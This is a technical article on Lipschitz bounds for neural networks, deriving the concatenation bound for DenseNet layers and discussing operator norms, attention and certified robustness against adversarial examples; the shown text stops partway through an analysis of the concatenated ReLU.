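# Lipschitz Bounds for Concatenated Network Blocks and Certified Robustness

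## Dense blocks, p-norms and Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz bound on a neural network is a number $K$ such that moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than $K$ times that distance. Such bounds matter most for classifiers, whose decisions can flip after very small changes to the input. The bound is easy to work out for a plain network, which is a chain of layers. Densely connected networks also concatenate the outputs of several functions, which requires another rule whose result depends on how one measures distance.

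### Small changes that flip a decision

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named inputs altered in this way "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every network and every sample they tried, the search found a change that was hard to see. They showed altered pictures that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, all labelled "ostrich"; the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise causes far fewer errors. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable but still left about half of them correctly classified, while changes found by the search, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, left none.

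Current models that process images and text together are still highly vulnerable to the same attacks, according to *T-VSS* (2026), a paper on defending such models. Many defences have been proposed, but a typical one works against the attacks known when it appears and then fails against a stronger or merely better-tuned attack, as the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

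A Lipschitz bound is a different kind of protection, because it holds for every perturbation of a given size, whether or not anyone has thought of it. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest. If a perturbation can move the scores only so far, and the winning class leads by more than that movement could make up, the decision stands. (The certified radius is the exact form of this argument.)

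### Distance in the p-norm

"Size" and "distance" need a definition first. The $p$-norm of a vector $x$ with entries $x_1, \dots, x_d$ is

$$\|x\|_p = \left(|x_1|^p + \dots + |x_d|^p\right)^{1/p} \quad (1 \le p < \infty), \qquad \|x\|_\infty = \max_i |x_i|,$$

and the distance between two vectors is the norm of their difference. For $p = 2$ this is ordinary straight-line length. For $p = 1$ it is the sum of the absolute entries, the distance a taxi drives on a rectangular street grid. The vector $(3, -4)$ has length 7 in the 1-norm, 5 in the 2-norm and 4 in the ∞-norm.

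The three norms have different unit balls, the sets of all vectors of length at most 1. In the plane, the ball for $p = 1$ is a square with its corners on the axes at distance 1 from the origin. For $p = 2$ it is the unit disc. For $p = \infty$ it is a square with horizontal and vertical sides and corners at $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$. Each ball contains the one before it.

For an image, represented as a vector of pixel values, the choice of $p$ determines which changes count as small. An ∞-norm limit of 0.01 lets an attacker change every pixel by up to 0.01. A 1-norm limit of 0.01 applies to the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker can change a single pixel by 0.01 or divide that total among all the pixels.

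### The Lipschitz constant, and bounds on it

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ in the $p$-norm is the largest factor by which $f$ stretches any distance:

$$\mathrm{Lip}_p(f) = \sup_{x \ne y} \frac{\|f(x) - f(y)\|_p}{\|x - y\|_p}.$$

Equivalently, it is the smallest $K$ for which $\|f(x) - f(y)\|_p \le K \|x - y\|_p$ holds for all $x$ and $y$. Any $K$ that satisfies this inequality is a Lipschitz bound, and the function is then called $K$-Lipschitz. The name comes from the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who, as Brau and colleagues note, wrote down a condition of this form in 1864 while studying Fourier series.

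Papers sometimes report an upper bound as the Lipschitz constant. Earlier papers gave 1 as the Lipschitz constant of the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, but Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that it is 1/4. The value 1 is a valid upper bound, but it is four times the constant.

The gap is harder to close for whole networks because nobody knows how to compute the constant efficiently. Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing it in the 2-norm is NP-hard, even for networks with two layers. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) extended this result to every $p$-norm in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. With three layers, even approximating the constant to within some fixed factor is NP-hard.

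A formula in Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, makes it easier to see where the trouble comes from. Take a small network that adds up $n$ units, $f(x) = \sum_i \max(0, w_i \cdot x)$. Near a typical input some units are active and the others output zero, so the gradient of $f$ there is the sum of the active $w_i$. The Lipschitz constant in the $p$-norm turns out to be

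$$\mathrm{Lip}_p(f) = \max_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\}} \Big\| \sum_{i \in S} w_i \Big\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

where $q$ is the conjugate exponent of $p$. (It pairs 1 with ∞, and 2 with itself.) With 50 units there are already about $10^{15}$ subsets to compare. Shortcuts exist in special cases. For $p = 1$ the right-hand side asks only for the largest single entry of a subset sum, and one can find that by going through the coordinates one at a time, adding up the positive entries and the negative entries separately.

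In practice, people therefore use upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant, because an estimate that is too low gives no guarantee. An estimate that is too high still gives a valid guarantee, but a weaker one than the exact constant would.

### Operator norms

Layers are much easier than networks. A linear layer computes $Wx + b$ for a weight matrix $W$ and a fixed vector $b$. When one subtracts two outputs, $b$ cancels, and what remains is $W$ applied to the difference of the inputs. So the Lipschitz constant of the layer is the largest value of $\|Wa\|_p / \|a\|_p$ over nonzero vectors $a$, which is the operator norm $\|W\|_p$. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, list the three cases that have convenient formulas:

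- for $p = 1$, the largest absolute column sum;
- for $p = 2$, the largest singular value, also known as the spectral norm;
- for $p = \infty$, the largest absolute row sum.

Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The absolute column sums are 7 and 5, so $\|W\|_1 = 7$. The absolute row sums are 3 and 9, so $\|W\|_\infty = 9$. The matrix $W^\top W$ has 25 in both diagonal positions and −20 in the other two. Its eigenvalues are 45 and 5, so the spectral norm of $W$, which is its largest singular value, is $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$. Each norm is exact because $W$ stretches some vector by that factor. The vector $(1, 0)$ goes to $(3, -4)$, whose 1-norm is 7. The vector $(1, -1)$ goes to $(3, -9)$, which is 9 times as long in the ∞-norm and $\sqrt{45}$ times as long in the 2-norm.

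The column and row sums take one pass through the matrix. The spectral norm takes more computation, usually by the power method, which starts from a random vector, repeatedly multiplies by $W$ and then by $W^\top$, and measures how much $W$ stretches the result. Every vector gives a stretch of at most $\|W\|_2$, so the method approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the estimate is slightly too small to be an upper bound.

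Convolutions, the linear layers of most image networks, are also matrices, but very large ones with a repeating pattern. For $p = 1$ and $p = \infty$, one can replace each filter by the sum of its absolute coefficients and take the largest column sum or row sum, respectively, of the resulting small matrix. For $p = 2$, Gouk and colleagues point out that earlier work mistakenly rearranged the filter coefficients into a matrix and took its spectral norm. This matrix is not the one the convolution applies, and the two norms can differ greatly. Running the power method on the convolution itself avoids the problem.

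The usual activation function between linear layers is the ReLU, which replaces every negative entry with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Since $|\max(0,a) - \max(0,b)| \le |a - b|$ for any two real numbers $a$ and $b$, applying the ReLU to two vectors does not increase the absolute value of any entry of their difference. The ReLU is therefore 1-Lipschitz in every $p$-norm.

### Two rules for combining functions

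Suppose $f$ is $K_f$-Lipschitz and $g$ is $K_g$-Lipschitz, both in the same $p$-norm.

**Composition: the constants multiply.** Applying $f$ and then $g$ is $K_g K_f$-Lipschitz, since

$$\|g(f(x)) - g(f(y))\|_p \le K_g \|f(x) - f(y)\|_p \le K_g K_f \|x - y\|_p.$$

**Addition: the constants add.** The sum $f + g$ is $(K_f + K_g)$-Lipschitz, since by the triangle inequality

$$\|(f+g)(x) - (f+g)(y)\|_p \le \|f(x) - f(y)\|_p + \|g(x) - g(y)\|_p \le (K_f + K_g)\|x - y\|_p.$$

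Both bounds can be loose even when $K_f$ and $K_g$ are exact. Let $f$ double the first coordinate of a vector and halve the second, and let $g$ halve the first and double the second. Each has constant 2, so the composition rule gives 4, but $g$ undoes $f$, so the true constant is 1. The addition rule gives 2 for the sum of $x$ and $-x$, but this sum is always zero, so its true constant is 0.

The looseness builds up in a deep chain of layers. Szegedy and colleagues had already computed an upper bound for each of AlexNet's eight weight layers: 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Each is modest, but their product is about 790,000, before any factor for the network's normalisation layers. This bound allows a perturbation of length 0.001 to move the scores by almost 800, so it is useless as a guarantee. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but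 a large one does not show that they exist.

### The DenseNet

The architecture that makes concatenation important is the DenseNet, which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*. It was a response to the residual network, or ResNet, in which each layer adds its input to what it computes:

$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + H_\ell(x_{\ell-1}).$$

Adding gives information and gradients a short route through a deep network. Huang and colleagues suspected that it also gets in the way, because the sum mixes old and new features, and they proposed to keep them side by side:

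$$x_\ell = H_\ell([x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{\ell-1}]),$$

where the square brackets mean concatenation, writing the vectors one after another as a single longer vector. (For images, the things joined are feature maps, or channels: grids of numbers, all with the same height and width.) Each $H_\ell$ thus works on everything computed before it, and $L$ layers have $L(L+1)/2$ direct connections instead of $L$.

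One can describe the same network as a chain acting on a growing vector. At each step a dense layer takes the whole vector $x$, computes some new features $f(x)$, and passes on both:

$$h(x) = [x;\, f(x)].$$

A dense block is a sequence of such layers. The number of channels that each layer adds is the growth rate $k$. If a block starts with $k_0$ channels, layer $\ell$ has $k_0 + k(\ell - 1)$ input channels. The growth rate can be small, 12 in some of the experiments, because no layer has to recompute earlier layers' features, so the network needs fewer parameters. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a DenseNet with 0.8 million parameters had an error rate of 4.51%, compared with 4.62% for a 1,001-layer ResNet with 10.2 million.

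Concatenation requires maps with the same height and width, but image networks need to shrink their maps as they go. So a DenseNet has several blocks with transition layers between them. A transition layer normalises its input, applies a 1×1 convolution (which mixes channels but not neighbouring pixels), and averages each 2×2 square of pixels into one. In the versions with compression, the convolution also halves the number of channels.

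DenseNet-121, the smallest of the networks that Huang and colleagues built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has blocks of 6, 12, 24 and 16 dense layers and a growth rate of 32. The channel counts follow from these numbers and the halving:

| Block | Dense layers | Map size | Channels in | Channels out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 256 |
| 2 | 12 | 28 × 28 | 128 | 512 |
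| 3 | 24 | 14 × 14 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 × 7 | 512 | 1,024 |

Inside each of these dense layers, $f$ applies batch normalisation, ReLU and a 1×1 convolution down to 128 channels, then batch normalisation, ReLU and a 3×3 convolution down to 32. The composition rule applies to $f$, but the product must include the normalisation layers, so the convolutions' norms alone do not give a bound for a DenseNet. At test time, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed number, which is large wherever the channel varied little during training. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that the Lipschitz constant of a network with such layers can grow exponentially with depth even if every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1.

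The transition layers are also chains. Their averaging step never increases distances, and in the 2-norm it at least halves them. For a residual block, the addition rule gives $1 + K_f$, because the identity map has constant 1. Only the dense layer $[x; f(x)]$ is not directly covered by either rule. The outputs of the identity and $f$ occupy separate coordinates, so they cannot cancel as the terms of a sum can, and how the concatenation bound combines their constants depends on $p$.

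## The bound for a concatenation of functions

Let $f_1, \dots, f_k$ be functions that all take the same input $x$, and let

$$h(x) = [f_1(x);\, f_2(x);\, \dots;\, f_k(x)]$$

be the function that joins their outputs. The $f_i$ are the parts of $h$. A dense layer has two parts, the identity and the function that computes the new features. If each $f_i$ has a Lipschitz bound $K_i$ in the $p$-norm, then $h$ has the Lipschitz bound

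$$\left(K_1^p + \dots + K_k^p\right)^{1/p} \quad (1 \le p < \infty), \qquad \max_i K_i \quad (p = \infty).$$

This is the concatenation bound.

### Derivation

Take two parts and a finite $p$, and move the input from $x$ to $y$. The difference $h(x) - h(y)$ is one long vector, which lists the entries of $f_1(x) - f_1(y)$ and then those of $f_2(x) - f_2(y)$. The $p$-th power of a $p$-norm is just a sum over entries, so it splits at the point where the first part ends:

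$$\|h(x) - h(y)\|_p^p = \|f_1(x) - f_1(y)\|_p^p + \|f_2(x) - f_2(y)\|_p^p.$$

Up to here nothing is lost, since both sides are equal. The next step replaces each term by the most it could be, using the part's own bound:

$$\|h(x) - h(y)\|_p^p \le K_1^p \|x - y\|_p^p + K_2^p \|x - y\|_p^p = (K_1^p + K_2^p)\,\|x - y\|_p^p.$$

Taking the $p$-th root gives

$$\|h(x) - h(y)\|_p \le (K_1^p + K_2^p)^{1/p}\, \|x - y\|_p.$$

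The same argument works for $k$ parts, with $k$ terms in the sum. Joining the parts two at a time gives the same bound. For example, with three parts, putting $(K_1^p + K_2^p)^{1/p}$ and $K_3$ into the two-part formula gives $(K_1^p + K_2^p + K_3^p)^{1/p}$.

For $p = \infty$ there is no power to split, but the largest entry of the joined difference must lie in one of the parts. Hence

$$\|h(x) - h(y)\|_\infty = \max_i \|f_i(x) - f_i(y)\|_\infty \le \max_i K_i \, \|x - y\|_\infty.$$

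For example, suppose the input is a single number $x$ and we concatenate $3x$ and $-4x$. These functions have Lipschitz constants 3 and 4 in every norm, so the bound is 7 for $p = 1$, 5 for $p = 2$ and 4 for $p = \infty$. The bound is exact in all three cases, because raising $x$ by 1 changes the output by $(3, -4)$, which has length 7, 5 and 4 in the respective norms.

When all $k$ parts have the same constant $K$, the bound becomes $k^{1/p} K$:

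| Norm | Bound for $k$ equal parts | $k = 4$ | $k = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | $kK$ | $4K$ | $64K$ |
| $p = 2$ | $\sqrt{k}\,K$ | $2K$ | $8K$ |
| $p = \infty$ | $K$ | $K$ | $K$ |

(The rows are comparable only if the parts really do have the same constant in all three norms. The matrix example in the previous section had operator norms 7, 6.71 and 9.)

The middle row also gives a bound for unequal parts if the largest constant is used for every part. *UniOD* (2025), a paper on detecting outliers, has a lemma of this form, $\sqrt{k} \cdot \max_i K_i$. It follows from the concatenation bound but is considerably looser when one constant is much larger than the rest. For three parts with constants 1, 1 and 10, the concatenation bound is $\sqrt{102} \approx 10.1$, while the lemma gives about 17.3.

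### Different norms for inputs and outputs

So far the same $p$ has measured the input and the output. Sometimes that is inconvenient. An attacker's budget may be a limit on each pixel, which is an ∞-norm limit, while the analysis of the later layers uses the 2-norm. Luo and colleagues define a constant for such cases: $f$ is $K_{s \to r}$-Lipschitz if

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\|_r \le K_{s \to r}\, \|x - y\|_s \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

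They remark that this definition is not standard in mathematics but is useful for certifying robustness.

In the derivation above, the splitting step used only the norm on the output. The input distance $\|x - y\|$ was a common factor that came along unchanged, and it could have been any norm. So if each part has a constant $K_i$ from the $s$-norm to the $r$-norm, the joined function has the bound

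$$\left(K_1^r + \dots + K_k^r\right)^{1/r},$$

or $\max_i K_i$ for $r = \infty$. The exponent belongs to the output norm. The input norm still matters, but only through the values of the $K_i$.

These values can change a lot with the choice of norms. The identity map has constant 1 when both norms are the same. From the ∞-norm to the 2-norm, its constant is $\sqrt{d}$ for inputs with $d$ entries, because a change of 1 in every entry has ∞-norm 1 and 2-norm $\sqrt{d}$. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 entries, so a dense layer that receives such an image directly has the bound $\sqrt{3072 + K_f^2}$, which is at least 55.

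A matrix is another example, with each row as a part that produces one number. If the input is measured in the 2-norm and the output in the ∞-norm, row $w_i$ has constant $\|w_i\|_2$. The rule for $r = \infty$ takes the maximum, so the bound is the largest 2-norm of any row. Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, uses this quantity, written $\|W\|_{2\to\infty}$, to limit the weights of some transformer layers.

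### When the bound is exact

Suppose from now on that the $K_i$ are the true Lipschitz constants of the parts, and that inputs and outputs have the same norm again. For a pair of inputs $x \ne y$, write

$$r_i(x, y) = \frac{\|f_i(x) - f_i(y)\|_p}{\|x - y\|_p}$$

for the factor by which part $i$ stretches their distance. By the splitting step, $h$ stretches the same distance by exactly $(r_1^p + \dots + r_k^p)^{1/p}$. For finite $p$ the Lipschitz constant of $h$ therefore satisfies

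$$\mathrm{Lip}_p(h)^p = \sup_{x \ne y} \sum_i r_i(x,y)^p \;\le\; \sum_i \sup_{x \ne y} r_i(x,y)^p = \sum_i K_i^p.$$

The left side uses the same pair of inputs for every part, while the right side maximizes each part separately, possibly at different pairs. The two sides are equal exactly when there is a pair of inputs, or a sequence of pairs, for which all the $r_i$ simultaneously reach or approach their maxima $K_i$. This is because each $r_i^p$ is at most $K_i^p$, so the sum can approach its upper bound only if every term does. For linear parts, this means that every part must stretch the same direction of input change by its maximum factor $K_i$.

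When $p = \infty$, the sum becomes a maximum, and the largest stretch over all pairs and parts is the same whether we maximize over the pairs or the parts first. So the concatenation bound is always exact in this case if every $K_i$ is exact.

The matrix from the previous section,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

shows both outcomes. Its rows are the parts $3x_1$ and $-4x_1 + 5x_2$. The Lipschitz constant of a linear function $w \cdot x$ in the $p$-norm is $\|w\|_q$, with $q$ the conjugate exponent, so one can work out the bound from the rows and compare it with the operator norm.

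| Norm | Constants of the rows | Concatenation bound | Operator norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | 3 and 5 | 8 | 7 |
| $p = 2$ | 3 and $\sqrt{41}$ | $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$ | $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$ |
| $p = \infty$ | 3 and 9 | 9 | 9 |

For $p = 1$, the first row reaches its limit of 3 only if $x_1$ alone changes, and the second reaches its limit of 5 only if $x_2$ alone changes. No change does both, so the Lipschitz constant is 7, below the bound of $3 + 5 = 8$. The more the parts respond to different directions, the further the constant can fall below the bound.

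### A dense layer always meets the condition

In a dense layer $h(x) = [x; f(x)]$, one part is the identity, and the identity stretches every distance by exactly 1. It has no preferred direction, so whatever pair of inputs suits $f$ best also suits the identity. The stretch of $h$ for a given pair is

$$\left(1 + r_f(x,y)^p\right)^{1/p},$$

which increases with $r_f$. Its supremum is therefore the value at the supremum of $r_f$, and

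$$\mathrm{Lip}_p([x; f(x)]) = \left(1 + \mathrm{Lip}_p(f)^p\right)^{1/p} \quad (1 \le p < \infty), \qquad \mathrm{Lip}_\infty([x; f(x)]) = \max(1, \mathrm{Lip}_\infty(f)).$$

These are equalities for any Lipschitz function $f$, linear or not.

When $f$ is linear, we can check these bounds with the formulas for operator norms. Let $f(x) = Wx$ with the matrix above, so that the layer is the identity matrix stacked on $W$. For $p = 1$, stacking adds 1 to each absolute column sum, so the largest goes from 7 to $1 + 7 = 8$. For $p = \infty$, the absolute row sums are now 1, 1, 3 and 9, so the largest is still 9. For $p = 2$, multiplying the transpose of the stacked matrix by the stacked matrix gives $I + W^\top W$. Adding the identity raises each eigenvalue of $W^\top W$ by 1, so the largest goes from 45 to 46 and the spectral norm is $\sqrt{1 + 45} = \sqrt{46}$.

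A residual layer has no such guarantee, because its two terms can cancel, as $x$ and $-x$ do. The dense layer $[x; -x]$ has constant $2^{1/p}$, which matches the formula.

The result applies only to a single layer and does not help with finding $\mathrm{Lip}_p(f)$. In a DenseNet, $f$ is itself a chain of layers, and usually only the product of their constants is available. If this product overestimates the constant of $f$ by a factor $c$, the dense layer's bound is also too high, by a factor of at most $c$. For $[x; f(x); g(x)]$, the formula is exact if one treats $[f; g]$ as a single function and knows its constant. Using $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ and $\mathrm{Lip}(g)$ separately may overestimate the constant, because $f$ and $g$ may stretch the input most in different directions.

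Finally, the proof works only when inputs and outputs are measured in the same norm. For example, take inputs with four entries, and measure inputs in the 2-norm and outputs in the 1-norm. The identity then has constant 2, reached only when all four entries change by the same magnitude, while $f(x) = x_1$ has constant 1, reached only when $x_1$ changes alone. The rule gives 3 for $[x; x_1]$, but the true constant is $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$.

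### How the rule entered the literature

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) states the rule for two functions and $p = 2$, as $\sqrt{L_1^2 + L_2^2}$, alongside the rules for composition and addition. Its goal was a single procedure for bounding the Lipschitz constants of large image networks with different designs. Earlier work had needed a new analysis for each slightly different component. With these three rules and a bound for each kind of layer, a program can compute a bound for a network recursively.

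They also used the rule inside a single convolution. A convolution applies one matrix $W'$, its rearranged filter coefficients, to every patch of the image. The patches overlap, so one can think of the operation as two steps: copy each pixel into all the patches that contain it, then apply $W'$ to each patch. If no pixel lies in more than $n$ patches, the copying is at most an $n$-fold concatenation of the identity, and its constant is at most $\sqrt{n}$. The second step costs only $\|W'\|_2$, however many patches there are, because each copy of $W'$ has an input of its own. Tsuzuku and colleagues thus obtained

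$$\|W'\|_2 \le \|\mathrm{Conv}\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|W'\|_2.$$

For a 3×3 filter that moves one pixel at a time, $n$ is 9, so the norm of the rearranged matrix can underestimate the norm of the convolution by a factor of up to 3. Gouk and colleagues warned against using the first norm in place of the second.

The second of these steps shows why it matters that the parts of a concatenation share their input. When the functions have separate inputs, the largest of their constants is a valid bound in every $p$-norm. *Generative Models as Distributions of Functions* (2021) includes a lemma that uses the root of the summed squares for $(g(x), h(y))$, where $x$ and $y$ are separate. The lemma is correct, but its bound is larger than necessary. With constants 3 and 4 it gives 5, although 4 is also valid.

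The bound for general $p$ came from work on invertible networks. *Invertible DenseNets* (Perugachi-Diaz, Tomczak and Bhulai, 2020) builds a generative model from blocks of the form $x + g(x)$, where $g$ is a dense block. The map $x + g(x)$ is invertible whenever the Lipschitz constant of $g$ is below 1, so the paper bounds the Lipschitz constant of each dense layer. Its appendix gives the derivation above for two functions and any $p \ge 1$, although the model uses only $p = 2$. *Invertible DenseNets with Concatenated LipSwish* (Perugachi-Diaz, Tomczak and Bhulai, 2021) repeats the derivation.

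Both papers derive an inequality and then write the result as an equation,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(h) = \sqrt[p]{K_1^p + K_2^p}.$$

In general, the equation gives only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a concatenation. The 2021 paper contains a counterexample to equality. Its new activation function concatenates $\mathrm{LipSwish}(x)$ and $\mathrm{LipSwish}(-x)$, where LipSwish is a smooth relative of the ReLU with Lipschitz constant 1. The equation would make the constant of the pair $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$, but Perugachi-Diaz and colleagues calculate the actual value, about 1.004, and use that instead. The error does not affect their model, because invertibility requires only an upper bound and the equation is true for the dense layer, the case they had in mind.

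The inequality appears in later work. Luo and colleagues state it in their survey for two functions and $1 \le p < \infty$, as $\mathrm{Lip}_p(h)^p \le \mathrm{Lip}_p(f)^p + \mathrm{Lip}_p(g)^p$. Brown, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) prove it for $k$ functions and $p = 2$ in *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks*. Their version also allows the inputs to come from a restricted set, which is necessary for some kinds of part.

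### Parts that have no Lipschitz constant

The rule applies only if every function $f_i$ has a finite Lipschitz constant $K_i$. If one $f_i$ has no finite constant, neither does the concatenation $h$, because $\|h(x) - h(y)\|_p \ge \|f_i(x) - f_i(y)\|_p$ for every $i$.

At test time, every layer of a DenseNet meets this requirement. Layer normalisation, which transformers commonly use, meets it only because of a small constant $\epsilon$. It divides each input's features by their standard deviation, which can be zero, and adding $\epsilon$ under the square root keeps the divisor above zero. Brown and colleagues bound its Lipschitz constant by $2/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ times the largest learned scale factor. This bound is about 632 for $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and scale factors of 1.

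Attention, the characteristic operation of transformers, does not meet the requirement at all. An attention head takes a sequence of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, such as one per word, and replaces each vector with a weighted average of linearly transformed copies of all the vectors. In standard dot-product attention, the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is proportional to the exponential of a scaled dot product between transformed copies of $x_i$ and $x_j$. A layer runs several heads on the same sequence, concatenates their outputs and multiplies the result by a matrix. The heads are therefore parts in the sense of this section, and one would like to apply the concatenation bound to them.

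Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any $p$-norm, including $p = \infty$. The reason is already visible when each $x_i$ is a single number and the weights are proportional to $e^{x_i x_j}$. Where $x_i = 0$, all the weights are equal and the output at position $i$ is the plain average. The derivative of that output with respect to $x_i$ is

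$$\frac{1}{N} + \mathrm{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_N).$$

If the other inputs are far apart, a small change in $x_i$ quickly shifts the weight from one end of the range to the other. For the sequence $0, t, -t$, the derivative at the first position is $(1 + 2t^2)/3$, which is 67 for $t = 10$ and 6,667 for $t = 100$, and grows without limit as $t$ increases. Concatenating such heads therefore gives no global bound in any norm.

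A finite constant returns if the inputs stay within a bounded set. Luo and colleagues quote a bound by Castin, Ablin and Peyré for inputs of size at most $\delta$, which for large $\delta$ grows like $\delta^2$. The example above grows at the same rate, so the square is a property of attention, and a cleverer proof would not remove it. Brown and colleagues derive a constant $L_j$ of this restricted kind for each head $j$ and then apply the concatenation bound to the $H$ heads of a layer. With $W_O$ for the output matrix, the result is

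$$\|W_O\|_2 \left(L_1^2 + \dots + L_H^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

They explicitly exclude unbounded inputs.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) states that the restriction to bounded inputs is not a serious limitation in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite and therefore bounded. The resulting constant is finite but may be large. Kim and colleagues point out that it also depends on the range of the inputs, so anyone who uses it must know that range, and a bound for one range may be invalid for a wider one.

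Gated layers such as SwiGLU, which is widely used in transformers, also lack a finite Lipschitz constant. SwiGLU multiplies two transformed copies of its input entry by entry, so its output can grow like the square of the input, and the slope of a square has no upper limit. Pethick gets a finite constant by normalising the input first, which bounds its size before the multiplication. The same step gives a finite constant for a variant of attention whose weights sum to 1 in every row and every column.

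Kim and colleagues instead changed how the attention weights are computed. They replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between the transformed vectors and used the same matrix to transform both. The resulting layer is Lipschitz on all inputs, with bounds that grow with the sequence length $N$ like $\log N$ for $p = \infty$ and $\sqrt{N} \log N$ for $p = 2$. As in the concatenation bound, the heads are combined through maxima for $p = \infty$ and through the root of a sum of squares for $p = 2$.

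## When the true constant is smaller than the bound

The concatenation bound uses only the Lipschitz constant of each part, so it can exceed the true constant when no single change of input stretches every part by its maximum. Analyzing the parts jointly can often give a tighter bound.

### Stacked matrices

Suppose the parts are linear, $Ax$ and $Bx$. Joining them amounts to multiplying $x$ by a taller matrix, with $A$ stacked on top of $B$. If the input changes by $a$, the squared 2-norm of the output change is

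$$\|Aa\|_2^2 + \|Ba\|_2^2 = a^\top (A^\top A + B^\top B)\, a.$$

For vectors $a$ of length 1, the largest value of the right-hand side is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix in brackets. Hence

$$\mathrm{Lip}_2([Ax; Bx]) = \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(A^\top A + B^\top B)}.$$

*Generative Models as Distributions of Functions* then derives the concatenation bound using Weyl's inequality, which bounds the largest eigenvalue of a sum of symmetric matrices by the sum of their largest eigenvalues. The inequality is strict unless $A^\top A$ and $B^\top B$ share an eigenvector for their largest eigenvalues.

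If $A = B = I$, the identity matrix, then $A^\top A + B^\top B = 2I$ and the true constant is $\sqrt{2}$, the same as the bound. If instead $A = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$ and $B = \mathrm{diag}(0, 1)$, one part keeps the first coordinate and the other keeps the second. Both parts still have constant 1, so the bound is still $\sqrt{2}$, but $A^\top A + B^\top B = I$, so the true constant is 1.

Other pairs lie in between. If each part measures the input along one direction, and the two directions form an angle $\theta$, the eigenvalues in the plane they span are $1 + \cos\theta$ and $1 - \cos\theta$. For angles up to 90° the constant is therefore $\sqrt{1 + \cos\theta}$:

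| Angle between the directions | True constant | Concatenation bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| 30° | 1.366 | 1.414 |
| 60° | 1.225 | 1.414 |
| 90° | 1 | 1.414 |

The constant cannot fall below the larger of the two parts' constants, because the joined output contains each part's output. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) proves a two-sided estimate of this kind for matrices placed side by side. Transposing a matrix leaves its singular values unchanged, so the estimate also holds for stacked matrices. If $A$ and $B$ have spectral norms $K_A$ and $K_B$, the spectral norm $s$ of the stack satisfies

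$$\max(K_A, K_B) \le s \le \sqrt{K_A^2 + K_B^2} \le \sqrt{2}\,\max(K_A, K_B).$$

If the constant for each part is exact, the bound is at most 41% too large for two parts, and too large by at most a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ parts. The bound is off by this full factor when, for example, 64 parts each return a different coordinate of a vector with 64 entries. The joined function is then the identity, which has constant 1, but the bound is $\sqrt{64} = 8$.

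Random matrices give a rough idea of a less extreme case. A large $N \times d$ matrix of independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1 has a spectral norm close to $\sqrt{N} + \sqrt{d}$. For two such matrices of size $d \times d$, the bound is about $2.83\sqrt{d}$ and the norm of the stack is about $2.41\sqrt{d}$, so the bound is 17% too large. For 64 matrices, it is 78% too large. Trained weights are not random and may be better or worse aligned.

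### Functions that are steep in different places

Nonlinear parts can miss each other in another way, because they may be steep at different inputs. For differentiable functions the Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, over all inputs. The Jacobian of a concatenation is the stack of the parts' Jacobians $J_f$ and $J_g$, so

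$$\mathrm{Lip}_2([f; g]) = \sup_x \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}\big(J_f(x)^\top J_f(x) + J_g(x)^\top J_g(x)\big)}.$$

The concatenation bound instead takes the steepest point of $f$ and the steepest point of $g$, wherever they are.

The simplest example is the concatenated ReLU, $[\mathrm{ReLU}(x); \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)]$, from *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (2016). It keeps the positive and the negative part of a number in separate coordinates, so that the negative part is not lost as it is in the ordinary ReLU. Each half has constant 1, and the bound for $p = 2$ is $\sqrt{2}$. To find the true constant, Perugachi-Diaz and colleagues go through the possible signs of two inputs $v$ and $w$:

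- If both are positive or zero, the second half outputs 0 for both, and the first half reproduces $v$ and $w$. The distance between the outputs is $|v - w|$.
- If both are negative or zero, the halves swap roles, and the distance is again $|v - w|$.
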